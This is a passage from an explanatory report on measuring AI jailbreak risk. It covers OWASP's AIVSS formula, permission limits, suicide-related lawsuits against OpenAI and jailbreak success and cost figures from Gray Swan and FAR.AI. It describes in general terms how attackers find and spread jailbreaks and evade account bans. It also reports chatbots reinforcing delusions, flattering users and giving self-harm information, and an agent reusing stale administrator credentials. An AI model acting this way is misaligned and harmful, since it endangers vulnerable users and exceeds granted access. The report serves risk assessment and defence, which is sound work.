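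Vulnerability databases are also a poor source on excessive permissions. If a company gives an agent administrator rights the agent doesn't need, the software still works as designed, so the vendor has no flaw to report. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act leaves a similar gap. Since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems*), but it doesn't cover how customers deploy agents, only the products themselves.

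### OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

OWASP, an open community that publishes free guidance on software security, tries to account for how an AI agent is deployed in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The system starts with a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. The current version, 0.8, dates from 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

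An assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. They are how far it acts without human approval, the power of its tools, how far ordinary language controls it, how much it relies on its surroundings, how unpredictable it is, how hard its decisions are to trace, how long it remembers, whether it can change identity, whether it works with other agents, and whether it can modify itself. With *C* for the CVSS score and *F* for the sum of the ten factors, the calculation is

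uplift = (10 − *C*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (*C* + uplift) × *M*

The uplift raises the CVSS score part of the way to the maximum of 10. *T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* reduces the result to account for other protections. It is 1 if they are weak or absent, 0.83 if partial, and 0.67 if strong and tested.

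One of OWASP's worked examples is an online assistant whose goal an attacker gradually shifts until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1. The factors add up to 6.5, a demonstration exists, and there are no effective protections, so

uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The flaw's rating has risen from low to high. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of focusing on patching the flaw. If the developer of this assistant removed its long-term memory and had a person approve its actions, *F* would fall from 6.5 to 5 and the score to 5.9, which is medium.

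This is sensible advice, but the example shows a weakness in the formula. The assistant has no external tools, can't change identity and works alone, so it scores zero on three of the factors that matter most for exposure. It still reaches 7.1 because the formula gives being unpredictable or hard to trace as much weight as having powerful tools. In another of OWASP's examples, an agent keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session and uses them. Its CVSS score is 8.7 and its AIVSS score is 9.7. The two agents are 6.6 points apart on CVSS but only 2.6 apart on AIVSS.

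All ten of OWASP's worked examples score high or critical. OWASP chose them to illustrate serious risks and assumed no effective protections, so milder cases would score lower. But a company that used the same assumptions for its own agents might score nearly all of them near the top of the scale and learn little about which to restrict first.

An agent's tools affect the result mainly through the CVSS score. AIVSS requires version 4.0 of CVSS, which rates damage to other systems as well as the one under attack, and OWASP tells assessors to count every system the agent can reach. In the example with the administrator's credentials, the separate factor for tools adds only 0.13 points. The published Copilot scores use version 3.1, so an assessor would have to rescore those flaws before applying AIVSS.

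Results also depend heavily on the version of AIVSS, so a score can't be interpreted without its version number. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with the agentic score. One threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 came out at 6.3, which implies an agentic score of about 4 out of 10. Taking the agent into account therefore made the threat look less severe. With the same figures and no effective protections, version 0.8 gives 9.3.

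OWASP advises treating scores as close as 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, and never averaging scores across flaws. It also describes the 0.67 for strong protections as provisional, a value its contributors agreed on but have not yet checked against experience.

Unlike AIVSS, Anthropic's jailbreak scale rates a technique by what it unlocks and how easily people can use it. Resilient Cyber argues that Anthropic's criteria will need to account for the systems and data the model can reach and the actions it can take. The newsletter's author, a founding member of the AIVSS project, would like the two efforts to converge, possibly at OWASP.

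### Firm permissions and unreliable refusals

Many security specialists object to judging an agent by its refusal rate, because a refusal is only probable, while an agent can't use a permission it doesn't have, however cleverly somebody asks. If each attempt at a bypass is independent and has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 500 times has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. Resilient Cyber also cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how rare the successful prompts are, so refusals may still stop most attackers. But since it rules out a perfect filter, there is no reason to wait for one before restricting what agents can do.

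Practitioners seem to be moving towards this view. In September, OWASP (2026) published a new Agent Control Standard and a list of the ten main risks for language model applications, which ranks "excessive agency" third, up from sixth. This means giving a system more tools, credentials or freedom than is safe. Constantin reports that the list used recorded incidents for the first time, 6,639 in all, but that they counted for only a quarter of the ranking. The rest came from practitioners' opinions, so the rise isn't proof that such incidents have become more common.

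Steve Wilson, who co-led work on the list and is an executive at a security company, recommends giving the model read-only tools where possible and having it make requests under the user's own limited identity. He also recommends a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. His employer may profit from this advice, but the advice follows fairly directly from the four questions about exposure.

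An agent with few permissions may not be worth having. OWASP's scoring guide acknowledges that agents depend on their tools to be effective. If the retailer's server agent could only read logs, it could diagnose a fault at night but would have to wake somebody to repair it. Requiring human approval also becomes less useful as requests increase, because an employee who receives 200 a day will probably stop reading them. Nor can permissions detect dishonesty. A $40 refund for a real order passes the same payment checks whether the parcel was lost or the customer is lying, so a person or another system still has to judge the request.

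The objection is right about the worst outcomes, and the reply is right about most of an agent's daily work. Broad permissions can also exclude the most dangerous actions. The retailer could let its server agent restart any machine and restore yesterday's version of the shop, but not touch the backups or copy the customer database. The agent could then fix many faults by itself, and a bypass would cause an interruption that staff could reverse. A few jobs, such as repairing the database, would require a more dangerous permission. The retailer could grant it for an hour with an engineer watching, or accept that it is relying on the model to refuse harmful instructions during those jobs.

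Permission limits can also fail. In Owiredu-Ashley's test, the filter missed a tool, and the Copilot flaw rated 9.8 was a missing access check. These mistakes are easier to deal with than a jailbreak because a developer can list an agent's tools, test each check, and expect a repaired check to return the same result every time.

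## Harm to the people who use the model

Tight permissions limit what a bypassed agent can do to other people's money and records, but they don't protect users from harm caused by the conversation itself. A chatbot with no tools can give someone advice that injures them or agree with a belief that is making them ill. Users can also lose private data when an assistant follows an outsider's hidden instructions, but a conversation can harm them without any attacker.

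### Deliberate bypass, worn-down safeguards and children

An adult may deliberately bypass a safeguard and then act on the answer. For example, someone who wants to stop taking a heart medicine might be told to see a doctor, but get the model to give them a schedule anyway. If the schedule is wrong, they may end up in hospital. A jailbreak that makes the model less accurate can therefore increase the danger to the user, even though mistakes in the model's answers often cause attacks on other people to fail.

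Safeguards that worked at first can stop working over weeks of conversation, even if a user in distress never tries to bypass them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also found that its classifiers had sometimes failed to block such answers because they rated the content as less serious than it was. The model's safety training and the classifiers can therefore both fail in the same conversation.

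Longer conversations would carry more risk even if the model's training worked equally well throughout. If each reply had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of falling short, a conversation with 20 replies would contain at least one bad reply 2% of the time, and a conversation with 300 replies 26% of the time. Because the training weakens as a conversation goes on, later replies are more likely to fall short than this calculation assumes.

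A child may use a service whose answers suit adults, either by entering a false date of birth or because nobody asked for one. The model can then follow its policy exactly and still give a 12-year-old something that its developer would never have approved for that age. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had historically specified a single ideal behaviour for all users, and had later added protections for those it knew to be under 18. Those protections don't help a child whose age the company doesn't know. Better safety training would not fix this problem, because the weakness is in the access rules.

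These situations overlap, since a teenager can be in distress and a person in distress can bypass a refusal on purpose. Much of the best-known lawsuit on the subject is about which of these situations occurred.

### Why attack success rates miss most of this

An attack success rate works reasonably well for adults who deliberately bypass a model's safeguards, because testers can make the same kind of forbidden request and grade the answer. Users in distress aren't trying to bypass anything, and the safeguards may fail them after hundreds of messages. The usual test sends one request in a new conversation, so even if the model refuses every time, the test doesn't show how it would reply that late in a conversation.

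An answer can harm the user without containing any forbidden information. In an example from OpenAI, a user who has not slept for two nights enthusiastically tells the model that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The company admitted that ChatGPT might miss the danger and reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. A judge model that checks for dangerous instructions would find none in such a reply.

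Refusals cause the opposite error. An attack success rate counts a bare refusal as safe, but it may be one of the worst replies to someone in crisis because it offers them nothing. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the person's feelings and direct them to help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. A useful test has to check whether the model does this.

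An answer that is acceptable for an adult can harm a child, but test prompts usually aren't tied to a user of any particular age. A service could have an attack success rate of 0% on a tester's adult account and still treat thousands of children as adults. Assessors therefore need to know the share of minors whom the system classifies as adults.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes tests that use difficult long conversations based on real situations. The company estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in these tests. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the result doesn't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announces further tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

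Grading the replies is hard even for specialists. When OpenAI had clinicians rate the same responses, they agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. The problem extends beyond one company. A study by the research institute RAND of how chatbots answer questions about suicide found a need for "further refinement" in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, Fortune (2025) reported.

### The Raine family's suit

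Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes it as the first suit of its kind against the company.

The *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the family's lawyers, alleges that OpenAI twice weakened its safeguards. According to the complaint, ChatGPT was originally instructed to refuse outright when a user asked about self-harm. In May 2024, it alleges, OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to let such users feel heard and never end the conversation, but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. It also alleges that in February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its category of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

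According to the complaint, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and ChatGPT gave him harmful information and drew him away from his family. The increase followed the alleged change in February, but that alone doesn't show the change caused it, because someone in deepening distress may write more under any set of rules.

In November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it (Claims Journal, 2025). It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that, under its terms of use, Adam should not have used ChatGPT without parental consent or bypassed its protective measures (Davies, 2025). It described the bypass as intentional (The Decoder, *OpenAI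 rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

If OpenAI is right, the user deliberately bypassed safeguards that were in place, but if the family is right, OpenAI had already removed the main safeguard, so there was much less to bypass. The safeguards may also have worked at first and then weakened, as OpenAI says can happen in long conversations, though its general statement is not an admission about this case.

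The complaint describes thousands of chats, so the figure of 100 referrals doesn't settle the matter. ChatGPT's replies when the danger was greatest matter most, and the full transcripts should show them. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint had quoted selectively, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

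The court decisions recorded so far are procedural. In *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court combined the Raine case with eleven others on 3 February 2026, over the family's opposition, and paused all twelve until a trial judge could take charge. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side. Neither judge ruled on whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death or whether OpenAI was at fault.

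The proceeding is still growing. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced further suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. No court has yet tested the allegations in these suits either.

### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated the suits, have the same lawyers and used large identical passages. The eight complaints therefore shouldn't count as eight independent investigations that reached the same result.

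The states mainly allege that OpenAI assured the public, and parents in particular, that its harmful products were safe. They allege that ChatGPT assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also accuse the company of designing some models to flatter users and imitate human emotion so that users would become dependent on them, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works.

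Some plaintiffs point out that the guardrails are easy to bypass. In the Raine case, OpenAI treats a bypass as the user's misconduct. The states treat the ease of a bypass as evidence against OpenAI, arguing that a company that knows its guardrails are weak should not advertise its product as safe. On age, OpenAI relies on its rule that minors need a parent's consent, while the states point to the 12+ and 13+ ratings that the company claimed for its app. A 13-year-old with permission would satisfy both the rule and the ratings, but a parent who saw only the rating might reasonably have thought that the product suited a child of that age.

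OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It listed parental controls, break reminders and model protections suited to the user's age, conceded that no system can be perfect, and said it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. The list reasonably describes what the company offers now, but the parental controls date from September 2025 and the ChatGPT for Teens package from August 2026, so neither is a defense against allegations about conversations that took place before it was introduced.

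Unlike the Raines, a state suing for deception can generally win by showing that a company misled consumers, without proving that the product caused a particular person's injury. The states could therefore prove that OpenAI overstated ChatGPT's safety without establishing how many people ChatGPT had harmed.

### From a small percentage to a large number of people

Lawsuits describe individuals, and they can't show how common such conversations are. OpenAI published estimates in October 2025, when, as TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. The number of people is the share multiplied by the number of users:

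0.15% × 800 million = 0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million

By February 2026 the company had more than 900 million weekly users. Its update that month included no new percentages, so the last column below assumes the earlier ones had not changed.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
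| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would also overcount, since many of the same people probably appear week after week.

OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to measure, and that it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough of the real cases. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 users in every million are planning suicide, and that the software detects 800 of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, or about 700 people. It then flags about 1,500 people in a million, or 0.15%. Nearly half of those are false alarms, and the count misses 200 people who are planning suicide.

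Even a perfect count would measure how many people were at risk, not how many ChatGPT had harmed. The count relies on signs in users' messages, which indicate the user's condition but not how ChatGPT replied. Most of these people would presumably have been in distress even without a chatbot, and some will have received a reply that helped them.

Estimating the harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the conversation. If talking to ChatGPT changed the chance of a suicide attempt by one in 10,000 among 1.2 million people, it would cause or prevent 120 attempts, depending on whether the chance rose or fell. The published shares are compatible with either outcome.

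OpenAI has also published figures on the quality of the replies, but they don't show how many were poor. It estimates that an update in October 2025 made replies about suicide and self-harm fall short of its standards 65% less often in real use. It did not give the original rate. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.2 million people each received one reply, the first would leave 42,000 poor replies and the second 4,200.

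On a test of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated graders scored the updated model as 91% compliant, compared with 77% for its predecessor. The remaining 9% should not be applied to the 1.2 million, because OpenAI selected the test cases for their difficulty, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on tests of this kind do not represent average traffic. OpenAI also wrote the standards used for grading, so an independent estimate would be much more useful.

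### Rating the harm to a user

The severity of a user's injury depends on facts that a description of the bypass leaves out. Four of them matter most.

| What to establish | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|
| How vulnerable the user was | An informed adult who could judge the answer | A child, or someone in crisis or losing touch with reality |
| How long the contact lasted | One answer, which the user could check elsewhere | Weeks of conversation that had begun to replace other people |
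| Whether the user can recover | A wasted day or a small loss of money | Lasting injury or death |
| Whether the model offered help | Clear and timely help, which later replies supported | No help, or help that later replies contradicted |

It makes more sense to rate the outcome first by whether the person can recover, and to use the other three facts to judge how likely the same failure is to injure someone else. Adding up all four as points would be a poor method, because a death could then be rated moderate if the model had mentioned a crisis line often enough.

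A user can be harmed far more seriously without a jailbreak than with one. In a hypothetical example, one user bypasses a chatbot's refusal to get an aggressive diet plan, follows it for three days, feels faint and stops. Another user of the same chatbot never bypasses anything, but over six weeks its replies support his belief that colleagues are plotting against him, and he resigns and cuts off his family. The second user may recover his health with treatment, but perhaps not his job, and nobody around him was in a position to correct the model.

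Longer contact gives a safeguard more chances to fail and the user more time to become dependent. It also gives the developer more opportunities to notice the problem. A company could hardly have prevented the harm from a single unexpected answer, but it would have more chance to intervene when messages worsen over six weeks.

An assessor checking whether the model offered help should look at when it did so as well as how often. One referral when the person is most at risk matters more than a hundred at easier moments, and a referral loses much of its value if the next reply encourages the person to keep their thoughts secret.

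Suspending or banning an account, the usual response to misuse, makes sense for a fraudster but may cut off a person in crisis. In August 2025, OpenAI said it sent conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who could involve the police, but did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for privacy. It has since introduced safety notifications for parents, and in February 2026 it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. Both measures involve someone who knows the user, but only if a parent or the user has set them up beforehand.

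### Whether the user's own bypass reduces the developer's responsibility

In its filing in the Raine case, as LexisNexis quotes it, OpenAI attributes the harm partly to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The argument behind this has some merit. A developer that posts rules, trains its model to refuse and refers people to sources of help has taken precautions, and a person who deliberately defeats them has made a choice. If developers had to pay for every harm that followed a bypass, they might refuse to let their models discuss mental health or medicine at all, which would leave many people without information they use safely.

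According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raine family argues that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. On this view, a safeguard is part of the defect if the people it is meant to protect can easily bypass it. The company then can't blame a user for bypassing it, just as a pool owner can't blame a child for climbing a fence that was too low.

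Foreseeability matters to both arguments, because misuse is usually a much weaker defence when the maker could have expected it. OpenAI says that it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, so it clearly foresaw that people would ask for them. It is less clear that it foresaw how its safeguards would behave over months of conversation. In August 2025, four months after Adam's death, OpenAI said publicly that it had learned "over time" that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. The documents that the plaintiffs obtain from OpenAI may show when it learned this.

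There is little precedent so far. In an earlier suit against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, the judge let most of a family's claims go ahead and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) concludes from that case that a court may treat a chatbot as a product under product liability law. A family could then argue that the chatbot's design was defective, but would still have to prove it.

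A deliberate bypass should count most when an informed adult understood the warning and had to work to get round it. It should count very little when the user was a child or in crisis, because the safeguard was meant to protect people whose judgement might fail them. It should not count at all when the safeguard weakened only because the user kept talking. Terms of use add little in the last two cases, because a rule against circumvention can't restrain someone who doesn't know they are breaking it.

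Severity should also be assessed separately from responsibility. Even if a court decides that a user was mostly to blame and the company owes that user's family nothing, the injury is just as bad, and the next user can be harmed in the same way. A developer that lowers the severity rating because the user broke the rules will put off repairing a safeguard that has already failed.

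## How likely a bypass is to be found and used

The risk from a bypass depends on both how much harm it could cause and how likely someone is to find and use it. Researchers know much more about how likely a bypass is to be found than about how likely it is to be used, because they can attack a model themselves and count the results, but usually only the developer can see what real attackers try.

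### Five parts of likelihood

How many people use a jailbreak depends on how hard it is to find, how much skill it takes to use, how far it has spread, how many people want what it unlocks, and how long it works before the developer fixes it.

The cost of finding a jailbreak matters most while few people know it. Once somebody posts it on a forum, everyone who reads the post can skip the search. A rough estimate of how many people will then use it is

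users = *W* × *s* × *k* × *t*

where *W* is the number of people a month who want the help, *s* is the share of them who come across the jailbreak, *k* is the share of those who can make it work, and *t* is the number of months before a fix. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 people a month want the help, 5% come across the jailbreak and half of those can make it work. That makes five users a month, or 30 if the jailbreak lasts for six months. If the developer fixes it within a week, there will be about one. But if it reaches a popular forum and 40% of the interested people see it, even a fix within a week leaves about nine.

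How easy a jailbreak is, how far it spreads and how long it lasts also affect one another. An easy jailbreak tends to spread further, but wide use gives the developer more chances to notice it, so it may not last as long. One that a small group keeps to itself could work for much longer.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

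1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models to test their safety, publishes values for *p* in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of these tests. In November 2026, the tracker listed a 1.4% chance per attempt of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical weapons. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%.

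| Model | Chemical misuse, one attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 69% | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The last three columns are only illustrations, because real attempts are not independent. Suppose the success rate is 1.4% because 14 of every 1,000 prompts always work and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one prompt at random and sends it 50 times still has a 1.4% chance of success. One who sends 50 different prompts has a chance of about 51%, as in the formula, and one who copied a working prompt from a forum succeeds on the first attempt. Attackers can also learn from refusals, so their later attempts may be better.

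Gray Swan's public competitions, which offer prizes for breaking models, suggest that a minority of participants account for most of the successes. In one set of figures, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or with 2.8% of messages. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, had any success. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, and if every message had the same independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent just 100 would have only a 6% chance of failing every time. The 2.8% average is therefore a poor guide to what a particular participant could do, though the figures don't isolate the effect of skill, because many of the unsuccessful participants may have given up after a few messages.

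The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The competition figures count each message, but an attacker may need several messages to lead a model towards a harmful answer. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-message attacks. The two kinds of test ranked the models differently, so a developer that publishes only the single-prompt rate may be reporting the kind of attack its model resists best.

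### Why account bans matter

Developers can reduce the number of attempts as well as the chance that each one works. Suppose, with an invented figure, that every failed attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra has a 10% chance of getting the account banned. Each attempt then has a 1.4% chance of success and a 9.9% chance of a ban (0.986 × 0.1), and otherwise the attacker simply tries again. The chance that success comes before the ban is

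0.014 / (0.014 + 0.0986) = 0.12

An attacker with unlimited patience would eventually succeed if accounts were never banned, but bans limit that attacker to succeeding on about one account in eight.

The attacker can open more accounts, and five would bring the chance back to nearly a half. Bans therefore work best where a new account is expensive or requires proof of identity. They also depend on the developer noticing failed attempts. An attacker who first finds a jailbreak on a less closely monitored model may need only a few requests to make it work on the intended target. Bans don't apply to an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer, because using it doesn't require an account.

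### FAR.AI's estimates of the cost

The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, rather than a rate per attempt. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared the flagship models of four companies in tests between late June and mid-July.

The team assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical information, and the other half made the harmful purpose plain. The team then prepared 1,500 candidate jailbreaks, mostly based on publicly known techniques. Software made 1,000 of them by combining techniques at random, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500.

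The team first tested each candidate on eight requests per domain, because running every candidate on every request would have been too expensive. They tested those that succeeded on at least half on 24 more, and those that met the same threshold again on the full 72. They called a candidate universal if automated judges found the model's answers specific, relevant and actionable for at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

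| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The table also indicates how much skill matters. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points that the random search had exposed, but far more reliably. One person designed all 500 expert candidates, so another expert might do better or worse.

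The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what a careful attacker would spend on finding a first jailbreak and confirming that it is reliable:

cost = *c* × [*K*₁ + *s*(*K* − *K*₁)] × *N* × *r*

Here *c* is the price of one test. The attacker runs a quick screen of *K*₁ tests on every candidate and continues to *K* tests on the share *s* that pass. *N* is the number of candidates the attacker tries before one succeeds. The last factor, *r*, raises the cost when the successful candidates are near-copies of one another, because an attacker is less likely to come across one of ten versions of the same idea than one of ten different ideas.

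FAR.AI used eight tests for the screen and 103 in total for confirmation. Suppose that a test costs $0.05, a tenth of candidates pass the screen, one candidate in 50 succeeds, and *r* is 2. These four values are invented. The attacker runs 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 tests per candidate on average, and the cost is

$0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $87.50

On this measure, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $102 in chemistry and $206 in cyber. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost ranges from $307 in chemistry to $581 in cyber. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives only $24 for Grok in cyber, apparently because it uses the simple average instead.

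The announcement also claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. The technical results do not support this, because the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. This is encouraging, since biology is one of the areas where developers have invested most in safeguards.

### What a lower limit of $14,200 means

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues could give only a lower limit. If a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. The limit comes from the same 3/*n* rule that applies to years without a catastrophe. If 1,000 candidates fail, at most about three in 1,000 work, so an attacker should expect to test at least 333 before finding one. If FAR.AI had tested ten times as many candidates without success,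 the limit would have been about ten times as high, so the figure depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the safeguards.

Some attackers could afford $14,200. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' threat model has up to $30,000, but would also need FAR.AI's software or the skill to write something similar. The estimates cover only what the developers charge for using their models, and leave out the attacker's labour and the accounts lost to bans. Timm and colleagues present them as a fair comparison between models, not as an absolute price for attackers without the tools.

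Other omissions make the models look safer than they are. The team excluded methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, which take more resources but can work better against strong safeguards. In a sample that people had also judged, the team's automated judges missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, though they wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failures. On the other hand, nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the results may overstate the danger.

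Google DeepMind replied, correctly, that the leaderboard is not a full assessment. FAR.AI itself describes its standard as a minimum that doesn't guarantee security. Google could also reasonably argue that the test did not measure monitoring, which might catch an attacker who sends thousands of harmful requests. But these limits applied to all four models, and two of them withstood the same attacks. A fuller assessment would probably find more jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and would not remove the 249 that FAR.AI already found.

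### Newer models

FAR.AI's figures cover the products of July 2026, and several of these companies have released newer models since. Large differences between models appear to remain. In Gray Swan's competition from 16 to 27 November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a factor of 38. For biological misuse, the tracker gave rates of 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. All three were somewhat easier to break in biology than in chemistry. These rates cannot be compared directly with FAR.AI's, because FAR.AI counted techniques that work on most requests in a domain, while Gray Swan counts individual breaks.

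Developers' own figures show improvement too. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts in cyber, compared with 59% for Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, just over a fifth of what it was. OpenAI's *Safety overview* says the company strengthened protections because Astra had reached its critical threshold for hacking. Greater capability can cancel out such an improvement. If each successful bypass of the new model did five times as much damage, the expected harm from the same number of attempts would be slightly higher.

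A high safety score does not necessarily mean a low chance of a bypass. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines five evaluations, including one of whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. The index rewards a model both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. This suits a customer choosing a product, but a developer could raise a model's score by getting it to answer more harmless questions, without making its safeguards any harder to bypass. An assessor therefore needs the refusal rate under attack instead of the combined score.

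The index does reflect one difference between closed and open-weight models that attackers would exploit. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the safety classifiers, so Artificial Analysis tests these models locally without them. It tests closed models through the developers' own services.

### The resilience gap

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, compares a model's safety under ordinary conditions with its safety under attack. It first gives the model a baseline test, then applies widely known jailbreaks. The resilience gap is the fall in the safety score:

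resilience gap = baseline score − score under attack

Suppose one model answers safely 95% of the time in the baseline test and 75% under attack, while another scores 80% and 70%.

| | Baseline | Under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 75% | 20 percentage points |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 10 percentage points |

Model A is safer in both conditions, even though Model B has the smaller gap. A small gap can mean that a model had little safety to lose, so it should be read together with the score under attack. The gap is more useful for showing how far an ordinary safety test overstates a model's protection. A customer who saw only the baseline scores would expect Model A to give a harmful answer 5% of the time, but it does so five times as often under attack.

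MLCommons also reports the gap for each kind of hazard, which matters because a serious weakness can be missed in an average. For example, a hypothetical model whose score falls by 2 points on nine hazards and by 60 on the tenth has an average gap of only 7.8 points. If the tenth hazard is chemical weapons, that average is nearly useless for judging the model's risk.

Since the benchmark uses jailbreaks that people have already shared, the gap mainly measures protection against attackers who copy existing ones. It is a weaker measure of how hard it would be to find a new jailbreak.

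### How jailbreaks spread and how long they last

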